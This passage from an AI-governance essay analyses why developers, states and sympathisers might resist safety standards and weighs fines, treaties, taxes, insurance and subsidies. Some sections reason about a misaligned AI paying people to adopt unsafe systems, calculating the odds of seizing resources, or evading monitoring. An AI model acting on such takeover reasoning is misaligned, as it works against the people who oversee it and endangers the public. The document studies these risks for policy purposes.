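Some sympathisers might still support a standard. A successionist who wants a worthy successor could welcome a rule that kept out unworthy ones, and for a while she would support the same rule as people who want no successor at all.

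Subsidies also let people who value the diverted output recruit rule-breakers among users who would otherwise have complied.

### How large would a fine have to be?

Suppose a regulator requires everyone to use A, and inspectors catch half of the people who use something else. (These figures are illustrative and are not Christiano's.) A user who switches to B gains 0.1. Since she has a half chance of being caught, the fine must exceed 0.2 to deter her. C would leave her 0.2 worse off than A, so she would avoid it even without a fine.

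A payer who values a unit of diverted output as much as a unit of money would pay her up to 0.2 to use B and up to 0.5 to use C.

| Switch from A to | Gain without a subsidy | Fine needed | Gain with the largest subsidy | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.1 | above 0.2 | 0.3 | above 0.6 |
| C | −0.2 | none | 0.3 | above 0.6 |

With the largest subsidy, the payer replaces everything the system diverts, so only efficiency separates B or C from A. If the safe system's efficiency is *a* and inspectors catch a share *q* of offenders, the fine must exceed

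(1 − *a*)/*q*

If a regulator worked out what users gain from B and then set the fine at 0.25, it would deter all users without a subsidy but would not deter any who were fully subsidised.

A regulator also can't collect more than an offender has. If a fully subsidised user has only her one unit, the largest possible fine is 1, and it deters her only if *q* is above 1 − *a*.

| Advantage of unsafe systems | Efficiency of the safe system | Share of offenders inspectors must catch |
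|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | more than 9% |
| 43% (system A) | 0.7 | more than 30% |
| Twofold | 0.5 | more than 50% |
| Tenfold | 0.1 | more than 90% |

Rather poor inspectors could enforce a standard that costs users 10%. With a tenfold gap, inspectors would have to catch nearly everyone.

Closing the gap wouldn't remove the need for fines altogether. Someone with a *v* of 1.5 would still prefer C even to a perfect system, and with these inspectors only a fine above 0.5 would deter her.

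### What gap can society handle?

Christiano reached a similar conclusion without a model of fines. In the Arbital essay, he writes that society has a good chance of handling a 10% efficiency gap but is pretty unlikely to handle a tenfold one.

He relied partly on informal norms to deal with small gaps. He expected researchers and engineers to prefer projects that they think help people, which would slightly hinder unsafe projects and make safe systems a little better and easier to use. Laws could also be enough for a small gap, because the jurisdictions where AI development is most efficient could act without a worldwide agreement, and their rules would only need to put unsafe projects at a very slight disadvantage.

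He was unsure whether norms could make up for a large efficiency gap between safe and unsafe systems. He said he would be surprised if countries managed to block unsafe systems that were many times more efficient, a task he compared to nuclear disarmament. States have cut their nuclear arsenals a great deal since the 1980s, but nine still have them. Unlike nuclear warheads, a very efficient AI system would also earn its owners money.

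In July 2026, more than 1,200 people working at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build a plan for slowing AI down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Christiano was right that many researchers would act together, but their appeal to the government suggests that they didn't expect pressure inside their own companies to be enough.

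### Why people can't just opt out

A country that develops technology more slowly than others ends up with a smaller share of resources even if nobody attacks it. In *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Christiano said a cautious person could ignore the whole problem and live slowly on what she owns if property were completely secure. But most of the universe's resources don't belong to anyone yet, and whoever has the fastest technology will claim more of them. If one country is ten years ahead of another, everyone expects it to expand into space first.

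He gave two more reasons in an interview with Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP. If AI is by far the most efficient way to get work done, a person who refuses to use it has no comparable alternative. And by the time people realise things are going badly, the AI systems doing the work may be able to stop them from changing course.

Christiano told 80,000 Hours that competitive pressure is in some sense the only reason there is a problem. But he added that many people would still deploy AI as soon as it was practical, even if nobody forced them to hurry, because most people want nicer things next year. He guessed that without competition the problem might be a third as large. If that is right, people would still have a considerable private incentive to deploy AI early even under a perfect truce between companies and countries.

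He was also very uncertain whether developers could agree to avoid a race to the bottom. They may still need to agree even if alignment research improves. Christiano (2016) accepts in *Handling destructive technology* that solving the control problem only delays the need for global coordination, though he still thinks the work is valuable.

### Treaties between states

A national regulator can fine a firm that breaks a standard, but no equivalent authority governs states. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) argued that a treaty can survive without one only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

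The ten firms can represent ten countries. Using A instead of B costs a country 0.1 and prevents 0.2 of damage, which all ten countries would have shared equally, at 0.02 each. Five countries that gave up B together would only break even, so suppose a treaty needs at least six members.

With exactly six members, each gets 0.62, slightly more than the 0.6 it would get with no treaty. No member leaves, because the other five would then have no reason to continue. The four outsiders get 0.72 each, because they benefit from the cleaner result while still using B, so none of them wants to join. A treaty of all ten would give everyone 0.7, but it can't last, because any member that left would get 0.78 while the other nine carried on.

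Barrett finds that large treaties tend to be stable when there is little to gain from them, so greater danger can lead to less cooperation. Suppose that each use of B does 0.4 of damage instead of 0.2. A universal treaty would now raise each country's payoff from 0.4 to 0.7. But three members are enough to make a treaty worthwhile, and once three have joined, a fourth does better by staying out. The stable treaty shrinks from six members to three and achieves very little.

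The theory fits the motive of private return well, because every country in the example wants the others to sign. It fits shared values less well, because a government that welcomed what C did would stay out even if the treaty collapsed without it.

Barrett also assumes that all countries are alike, though real countries differ. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, discuss the possibility that a few great powers gain so much from safety that they would provide it regardless of what others do. In the example, a country that itself suffered 0.12 of the 0.2 damage from its use of B would go back to A even if no other country did. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately may also set off more racing.

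### When one developer is enough

A treaty can survive some free-riders if harm builds up with each use. But if a single release may be enough to cause a catastrophe, every developer capable of that release has to follow the standard. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) analyses this kind of situation. Several people want what is best for everyone, and each can act alone after estimating whether the action would be good. The one who acts is likely to be the one who has most overestimated the action's value.

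Suppose releasing a system would be a disaster, and each developer has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that at least one developer releases it is 23% with five developers and 64% with twenty. These figures assume the mistakes are independent, but developers who read the same evidence would tend to make the same mistakes.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should defer to the group to some extent, for example by following a majority. If the twenty developers followed a majority, at least eleven would have to make the same mistake for the group to get it wrong, and the chance of that is less than one in a billion.

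The argument for deferring to colleagues applies most directly when developers share values. A developer might believe that a powerful AI would be a good successor to humanity and that the world would be better for it. If she wants what is best, she may simply be wrong about the AI, and the disagreement of nineteen colleagues gives her a reason to reconsider. But if she values the growth of intelligence for its own sake, their doubts about human welfare don't matter to her, and the argument gives her no reason to wait. Either way, one such developer in twenty is enough to make the standard fail.

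### Is racing inevitable?

Models like these can make agreement look hopeless. In a preliminary paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) comes close to concluding that it is. He lists five conditions that together produce a lasting coordination failure, including that each party gains by defecting whatever the others do and that nobody can easily enforce restraint. He argues that AI meets all five and is harder to control than nuclear weapons were, because its civilian and military uses are inseparable, new developers can enter cheaply, and verification is impossible. He also does not expect repeated dealings to help, since they support cooperation only when the parties are patient and can see what the others do.

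His main evidence is the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But countries already at war with each other are among the least likely to agree on anything.

Verification may also be possible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would cap how much computing developers may use to train a model. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners use them for. The paper assumes the parties distrust each other and designs the checks accordingly. It argues that such a treaty would have been technically sufficient at the time, though new ways of building AI could weaken it.

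Other writers doubt that the United States needs China's agreement at all. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. If so, racing is partly a choice, at least for the country in the lead.

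The estimate may not persuade anyone in power. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would let the US slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. The implicit answer seemed to be that larger is always better. She thinks the fear of losing to China is more psychological than based on measured capability, since tests have consistently put Chinese models behind. If she is right, neither a bigger lead nor a better measurement of it will produce a slowdown.

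*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that people should at least build the ability to slow AI development if stronger evidence of danger appears. People who disagree about the danger today could still agree to this.

### Unworkable or unwise?

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, rejects global controls in the R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*. He thinks they won't work, because no major power will restrict itself while its adversaries press ahead. He also thinks they are unwise, because measures against one catastrophic risk can create another, including war. He prefers constant communication between countries, professional norms and other informal rules, along with treaties against some malicious uses. Meanwhile, he thinks the United States should have whatever capabilities its adversaries have.

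The first objection is strong when one country adopts safety standards before others, but weaker when a treaty binds everyone at once. Thierer's own advice also makes agreement harder, because a rival that sees the United States keeping up will conclude that it must keep up too.

His second objection is that a coalition trying to shut down another country's data centres by force might start a war over a danger that turned out to be small. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 1% and the risk from enforcement at 2% should oppose the treaty even if everybody would keep it. Disagreement about risk can therefore defeat a standard without any of the motives Christiano describes, such as making money from AI, admiring it or being paid by someone.

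Distrust can also prevent agreement. A government may want a standard and be ready to keep it, but refuse to sign because it expects others to cheat. In principle, three questions distinguish these cases.

| Why a party resists or breaks a standard | Does it want others bound? | Would it comply if sure that others did? | Would proof of danger change its mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private return | Yes | No, unless cheating is punished | Only if the danger is to itself |
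| Distrust | Yes | Yes | It is already convinced |
| Disagreement about risk | No | No | Yes |
| Shared values | No | No | No, if it still prefers the result |

A subsidised user would give the same answers as any other user until somebody offered to pay her, so anyone trying to identify her would have to look for the subsidy itself.

### The Seoul commitments

Companies have already made several promises that can be put to this test. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed frontier safety commitments, as Open Philanthropy notes. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds above which a model's risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below the thresholds.

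Companies only have to act once a model crosses a threshold, so people with very different expectations about AI can sign the same text. Open Philanthropy counts this as an advantage. But someone has to measure whether a model has crossed the threshold, and Open Philanthropy thinks capability tests are not on track to do this.

The signatories' record is mixed. By April 2025 some developers had published frameworks that specified dangerous capabilities in advance, such as helping people build weapons, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). As mentioned earlier, twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, so at least four of the 16 did neither in the year of the deadline. Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft ready by the deadline. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its promise of openness by releasing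 Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing information about safety tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

The most important promise, not to build a model that is too dangerous, is also the hardest to check because each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. OpenAI's clause about careless rivals and Anthropic's rewritten policy, both described earlier, don't necessarily break the Seoul text, but they make it easier to continue development than a plain promise to stop would.

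The two companies that loosened their promises cited their competitors as the reason, which fits either distrust or private return as the motive. Google had an obvious commercial reason to release its model before the paperwork was ready. The companies that published nothing may have thought the commitments hardly applied to them, since several of them don't build the most capable models. None of these lapses suggests that a signatory wanted unsafe AI for its own sake or took money to use it. Companies also faced almost no penalty for missing the deadline, which is like having a standard with a fine of zero in the fine example.

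### The proposal of November 2026

The next promise was no easier to enforce. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that it relies on the industry to regulate itself.

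On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could move as safety techniques improved. They argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand what it was doing.

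OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever, had already suggested that developers might agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year, and that an international body should inspect the largest projects. Three and a half years later, the companies still had no such limit.

OpenAI's stated reasons for wanting shared standards closely match the race models. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says such standards would let companies keep developing AI without putting the careful ones at a disadvantage. It also says that it had paused work on its most capable models, which hurt its competitive position, without knowing whether other developers kept comparable standards. A company would write this if it distrusted its rivals but was otherwise willing to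 be careful.

A company that mainly wanted to avoid stricter laws might make the same proposal, which doesn't specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. When OpenAI published an earlier set of policy ideas in April, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI liked some of them, but pointed to OpenAI executives' support for Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for industry-friendly rules. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) names Brockman as a leading donor. Such donations are a kind of subsidy, but they support lobbying for lighter rules, and nobody involved seems to be paying for what an unsafe system would do with its diverted output.

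### A yardstick that is easy to game

Any limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so a lower score is better. Pachocki reports its logarithm, also called loss, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and then to about 0.76, when OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he named neither the limit nor a date.

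Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight, but he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

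The main one is that loss describes a model after its first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach it to reason and to carry out tasks, which can make it far more capable without changing the loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with a capability score that Anthropic uses internally:

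| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure once it became a target. A limit on the first stage of training could also push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. He would rather combine several measures, including tests of finished models, checks on whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the companies.

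Kaplan may have been disagreeing about safety or protecting his company's interests against a rival. Each company might favour a measure that suits its own way of building models, and outsiders couldn't easily tell. But his objections are sound whatever his motives were. Pachocki had already admitted that perplexity misses gains from reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), who have no model to sell, reached a similar verdict in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* two days before Kaplan. They think a perplexity limit would be good but less good than other proposals. They note that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, and such a model would presumably score badly on ordinary text.

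The two companies seem to agree on the danger and differ over how to measure it. But a measure that is easy to manipulate causes trouble only if somebody would manipulate it. Companies that trusted one another could use a crude measure and correct its mistakes later. Kaplan's worry about manipulation therefore makes sense only if some developers would put private return first.

### Promises that outsiders can't check

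Anthropic's restraint faces the same doubts. On the day of OpenAI's proposal, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. He also asked Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training begin. Anthropic also decides itself which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule.

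Amodei's request for a law is better evidence of motive than the delay is. A company that planned to break a shared rule would have little reason to ask for one that the government could enforce, unless it expected the rule to hurt its rivals more. The request therefore suggests distrust, though it doesn't rule out private return.

Shared values have also come up as a motive, mostly in accusations. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz discusses an Axios report that executives at AI companies were pushing back against the view, said to be common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. He thinks the report largely repeated OpenAI's messaging about Anthropic, its competitor. Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, disavowed the idea, and Mowshowitz says Amodei opposes it too.

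Even a false accusation that a developer wants AI in charge could damage an agreement. If OpenAI suspects Anthropic of cheating for profit, auditors can reassure it by checking what Anthropic trains. The same audit will reassure OpenAI much less if it suspects that Anthropic wants AI in charge, because OpenAI would expect Anthropic to abandon the limits as soon as it had an AI it would trust with power.

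## What would weaken each motive?

Audits aren't the only remedy that works better on some motives than on others, and a few remedies weaken one motive while strengthening another.

### Making safe systems cheaper

Making safety cheaper weakens all three motives to some extent, without requiring a ban. In the earlier examples, a more efficient system A appeals to selfish users and mild sympathisers, and subsidising its users to switch costs more.

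In a race, however, developers may use part of the gain to go faster. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three developers that divide their computing between capability research, safety research and customers. A faster developer has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three ruins them all. In the main example, each puts half its computing into capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. Gan takes the 75% figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

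If safety research became 25% more productive and the developers kept to the same speed, the risk would fall to 63%. But a month's delay would then prevent less harm, so they would raise capability research to 61% of their computing, and the risk would fall only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26% to 34% of the benefit. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of two firms, finds that they may race even when safety advances almost as fast as they can develop AI. In both models, better safety research is worth having but doesn't remove the reason to race.

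### Charging for harm

Governments can also make unsafe systems more expensive. In the example of ten firms, a firm that switched from A to B ended up with 0.78 instead of 0.7 and did 0.18 of damage to the other nine. If it had to pay for that damage, it would have 0.6 left and would stay with A. Fines for accidents work in a similar way. Tsoy found that fines lower profits, while subsidising safety work raises profits but costs public money.

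Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, see practical advantages in using taxes for this. Governments already know how to collect taxes, and the revenue could pay for AI inspectors. In the United States, Congress can pass a tax bill with a simple majority, while many other bills need a larger one in the Senate.

The tax rate is hard to set because, as Faivre and Cen point out, the probability of an AI catastrophe is speculative. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the right charge for a release is $1 billion if it has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing the disaster, but $10 million if the chance is one in 100,000. Companies may also move to a country with lower taxes, or treat the tax as a fee and carry on as before.

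A government could instead tax something it can measure, such as computing. Suppose the tax doubles the price of computing. System A needs as much computing as B, plus a person to check its work, so its efficiency relative to B rises from 0.7 to 0.82. That is just enough for a selfish user to prefer it to B, which leaves her with 0.8. But the tax works only because A's extra cost is wages. If a safe system needs extra computing, as OpenAI's new monitoring does, the tax raises both systems' costs in proportion and doesn't change her choice.

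### Insurance

Liability does little to deter a company from risking damage it couldn't pay for. A company worth $5 billion loses no more from a $50 billion disaster than from a $5 billion one. An insurer that would have to cover more of the damage has a reason to demand precautions. But an insured company has less to lose from an accident and may become careless, a problem economists call moral hazard.

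In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when the insurer's influence outweighs the carelessness that insurance can encourage. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though the company didn't fund the research. He concludes that insurance is most useful for rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Customers and courts already give companies reasons to prevent small, frequent failures.

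Ordinary insurance policies almost always exclude catastrophes such as the failure of critical infrastructure, so Trout thinks governments would have to require cover for them. He compares two ways of doing so.

| | Weak requirement | Strong requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses | A few leading developers |
| What the policy covers | Many kinds of harm, mostly small | Named catastrophes, with no exclusions for them |
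| Amount | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | An outside insurer with a strong financial rating |

Under the weak requirement, insurers would compete for customers and wait to learn the risks from claims. The largest companies would insure themselves, which would change nothing. Under the strong requirement, few insurers would be willing to sell coverage. Trout suggests that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then have a reason to care about the others' precautions, because a disaster at one would cost them all. If developers refused, the government could force insurers to share the risk in a pool.

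Something similar exists for nuclear power, where American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges safer ones less. But insurers were unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and for businesses' losses in the COVID-19 lockdowns, and AI may surprise them too. Trout replies that an insurer can insist on sensible precautions without knowing the exact risk, and that a government agency would also struggle to estimate it.

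If courts hold a company liable only when it falls below normal industry practice, a single insurer for the whole industry can save money by keeping that standard low. Trout therefore prefers holding companies liable regardless of fault.

Insurance can also cover only limited losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that disasters costing the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers, and that much larger ones are all but uninsurable. Insurance could not compensate anyone for human extinction. It could make extinction less likely only if the precautions that prevent a $10 billion disaster also help prevent the worst ones.

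### Sanctions and rewards between rivals

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, return to their model of a race for one large prize, in which unsafe developers move *k* times as fast but may lose everything. They now let careful developers punish or reward their rivals. A punisher slows down a rival that skipped precautions, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it. A rewarder speeds up a careful rival, for example by sharing staff or knowledge. Either response also slows the developer that makes it.

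Punishment can help even if it slows the punisher as much as the offender. In the extreme case, it stops both, so neither wins the prize and the offender gains nothing by skipping precautions. Punishers can then spread throughout the dilemma zone, where unsafe behaviour would otherwise prevail.

A reward helps only if it adds more speed than it costs. Let *g* be the speed it adds and *h* the speed the rewarder gives up. Rewarders then spread at the expense of unsafe developers when the probability of disaster, *p*, satisfies

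*p* > 1 − (1 + *g* − *h*)/(3*k*)

With *k* = 1.5, careful developers who give no rewards need *p* to be above 0.78, while rewarders need it to be above only 0.67 if *g* is 1 and *h* is 0.5. But careful developers who accept rewards and give none do better than rewarders, so rewarders remain rare. They mainly help other careful developers spread, and unsafe developers can later displace those again. Punishment usually reduces unsafe behaviour more than rewards do.

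Punishment can also hold back useful innovation. In the innovation zone, where developers earn more if they all skip precautions, punishers can still take over if punishing takes little from them and a lot from their targets. In the earlier example with *p* = 0.2, each developer would then lose a sixth of its return. Rewards don't cause this problem, because unsafe developers keep their advantage when the risk is low. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows the risk and punishment when it is clearly high.

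The model counts only the developers' returns, so punishment that looks excessive in the model may be right for society. Rewards may also be riskier than they appear. In Han and colleagues' model, a careful developer does no harm by going faster, but in Gan's model, speed itself is dangerous because it leaves less time for safety research.

### Brokered deals

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a broker that would match rival developers that could usefully share computing, data or discoveries. Since these deals would bring powerful AI closer, the broker would charge a fee equal to the expected extra harm and spend it on alignment research. Governments would not have to force anyone to take part. Developers would use the broker if its fee was less than both the value of the deal and the cost of arranging it themselves, and the broker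 would exclude any that bypassed it.

Suppose a deal is worth $10 billion to two developers and adds $4 billion of expected harm. They pay a $4 billion fee and still gain $6 billion. If the expected harm is $15 billion, the fee is more than the deal is worth, so they don't make the deal. This is the right result, but the broker gets no money for research. Kapelko assumes that large developers would gain far more than any reasonable fee, which is doubtful if the possible disaster is enormous.

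The plan also fails if too much of the research it pays for makes AI more capable. Kapelko shows that safety research then can't catch up, however many deals the broker arranges. Even without that problem, progress may be slow. If little safety research is under way at the start, doubling the number of deals shortens the time needed by only about 30%.

Gan examines a more drastic form of sharing, in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and in the model they would slow to the pace that is best for them jointly. Real companies publish late and keep some findings secret, and what they do publish can be read by foreign rivals and by people who admire unsafe systems. Open publication could therefore weaken the profit motive while making it easier to act on shared values.

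### When cheaper computing lowers safety

Public money often makes computing cheaper for developers. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, the race model mentioned at the beginning, examines how this affects safety. In the model, each developer buys computing power at a given price per unit and divides it between performance and safety.

A developer with twice its only rival's performance has a two-thirds chance of winning. Safety here means the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so a safety of 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80% chance. (Christiano's *s*, by contrast, is a share of output.)

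If a developer uses *x* units of computing for performance and *y* for safety, then

performance = *m* × *x*^β

safety = *n* × *y*^α / performance^θ

The constants *m* and *n* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents β and α measure how quickly extra computing improves performance and safety, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a lower price leads two identical developers to buy four times as much computing for each purpose. Performance doubles. Safety would double too, but the higher performance divides it by 2^θ.

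| θ | Each developer's safety, before and after | Chance that neither causes a disaster, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 → 5.7 | 64% → 72% |
| 1 | 4 → 4 | 64% → 64% |
| 2 | 4 → 2 | 64% → 44% |

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager find that cheaper computing lowers safety when θ is greater than α/β, because safety then gets harder to achieve faster than the extra computing can make up for. A developer could put more of its new computing into safety, but it might lose the race. The paper's conclusions, including this one, come from solving many numerical cases, not from a general proof.

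### Who should get the subsidy?

A government can also subsidise a single developer. If the subsidy is large enough, rivals can no longer compete, so the developer doesn't need to hurry and can spend its cheap computing on safety. The chance of avoiding a disaster then approaches 100%, assuming the developer only wants to win. If it also wants powerful AI as soon as possible, it might keep rushing, and the public would have paid to give it a monopoly.

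A smaller subsidy can make things worse, even if it goes to a developer that is somewhat more careful than its rival. These figures are illustrative:

| Who gets the subsidy | Careful developer's risk of causing a disaster | Rival's risk | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | 20% | 72% |
| The careful developer | 7% | 30% | 65% |
| The rival | 12% | 15% | 75% |

Subsidising the careful developer leads its rival to cut corners to keep up, and the careful developer can't make up for the added risk. Subsidising the rival instead eases the pressure on it, and the careful developer doesn't lower its standards much in response. The case for helping the careful developer is stronger if its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

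Helping a developer that is behind can also intensify the race by bringing that developer closer to the leader. If safety becomes much harder as performance rises, a modest subsidy does less damage when it goes to the leader, but giving no subsidy may be best.

### Attaching conditions to public money

Jensen's summary of the model, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, suggests that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better than a general change in price. The same reasoning applies to users. As shown earlier, a 60% subsidy for everyone's computing can make a selfish user prefer C to A. But a discount of just over 18% for A's users alone is enough to make A better than B.

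Governments that only want new businesses can accept such conditions, as Wuxi's proposed support for OpenClaw showed. But if the audit is unreliable, the money will go to whoever is best at passing it, whether or not their AI is safe.

A subsidy may also end up benefiting the model's developer instead of the customers it was meant to help. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) notes that when a government subsidises businesses that use a model, the developer can change its fees and how easily customers can adapt the model, which may cancel out part of the benefit. A grant meant to help a hospital buy a safer system could then mostly raise its price.

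### Should AI systems be able to own property?

Safety conditions won't satisfy a payer who wants the diverted output. If that payer is an AI, governments could try to stop it from holding money or paying people. They could require an identifiable person or company to be responsible for every account, and ban AIs from paying anyone to use a particular system. The diverted output would still serve the AI's goals, but the AI couldn't use it to pay new users.

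A human sympathiser could hold the money for the AI, as Truth Terminal's creator did, or the AI could persuade people without paying them. A ban on payments is still easier to enforce than it may seem, because a court can fine the people who receive them.

The main objection is that secure property may give a misaligned AI a reason to cooperate. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of seizing resources worth 100 to it, and will lose everything if it tries and fails. The attempt is worth 5 on average. If the AI can lawfully earn and keep 6, it does better by obeying the law, but it loses that reason to obey if the government confiscates its earnings.

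The protection weakens as AI becomes more capable. If the chance of success rises to 10%, the AI must be able to keep more than 10, which also gives it more to spend on subsidies. A narrower rule could let it own property and spend money on harmless things but ban payments for adopting unsafe systems.

Even a narrow ban on subsidies could backfire. An AI that wants paperclips could get up to two and a half times as many by subsidising users as by buying paperclips. If the value of 6 it gets from its earnings depended on those subsidies, banning them could cut that value to 2.4, and the AI would again do better by trying to seize power. People would then have to let it earn at least twice as much to keep it cooperative. The narrow ban still seems better than a complete ban on property, because it leaves room for such a bargain. But it works only if the AI trusts people to respect what it owns.

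### People who think they are doing right

Charges can still deter mild sympathisers. If C's user has to pay 0.4 for the harm it does, somebody with a *v* of 1 gets 0.6 from C and 0.7 from A, so she chooses A. Somebody with a *v* of 1.5 gets 0.85 from C and keeps using it. She may see the charge as a donation to her cause and other people's disapproval as proof that she is brave.

Argument could lower *v* itself. Someone whose *v* falls from 0.5 to 0.3 will switch from C to A even if they still have some sympathy for C's goals. The best candidates for persuasion are people who want a worthy successor, because they may accept that a system with badly trained goals isn't one. Some people do change their minds, as Shapiro did. But if Kulveit is right that successionism comforts people who build AI, evidence against it may not make them give it up. Argument is also slow, and AI systems may become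 better at it than their critics.

Another option is to give successionists a say in what any successors might be like. Suppose a successionist thinks that a system available now has a 20% chance of becoming a worthy successor, while a slower public process has a 40% chance of producing one. She would then have a good reason to wait, but she would lose that reason if she came to think the process was certain to reject every successor.

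Offering to consider a successor to humanity works only if people mean it, and many would refuse to negotiate over humanity's future. The offer also wouldn't attract someone who values intelligence whatever its goals.

Restricting who can build or deploy powerful systems doesn't require changing anyone's mind. Such restrictions matter most inside AI companies, where one person who removed a safeguard could affect millions of users. But governments and employers could use them to punish people for their opinions. A test that excluded anyone who would accept an AI successor would probably exclude Sutton and Barnett, although there is no evidence that either has made a system less safe for that reason. People would also learn to hide their views, and a company could use the test to discredit a rival.

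Rules about conduct avoid most of this problem. A company could require two people to approve the removal of any safeguard, record who removed it, and limit access to its most powerful models. These rules would apply equally to a successionist, an employee taking bribes and a manager in a hurry. They offer little protection if the head of the company wants the safeguard gone, so somebody outside the company also has to be able to check whether the rules are followed.

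### Who can act alone?

One company or country can start most of these remedies, but some lose much of their effect if others don't follow.

| Remedy | Who can start alone | What can go wrong if others don't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper safety | One developer | Rivals may not learn or use the method |
| Rules for removing safeguards | One company | Other companies' systems remain exposed |
| Safety conditions on grants | One government | Developers take unconditional money elsewhere |
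| Charges and compulsory insurance | A country that developers can't easily leave | Developers move or build elsewhere |
| Limits on payments by AI systems | One country | Money moves through foreign accounts |
| A limit on the speed of development | One developer | Rivals keep racing |

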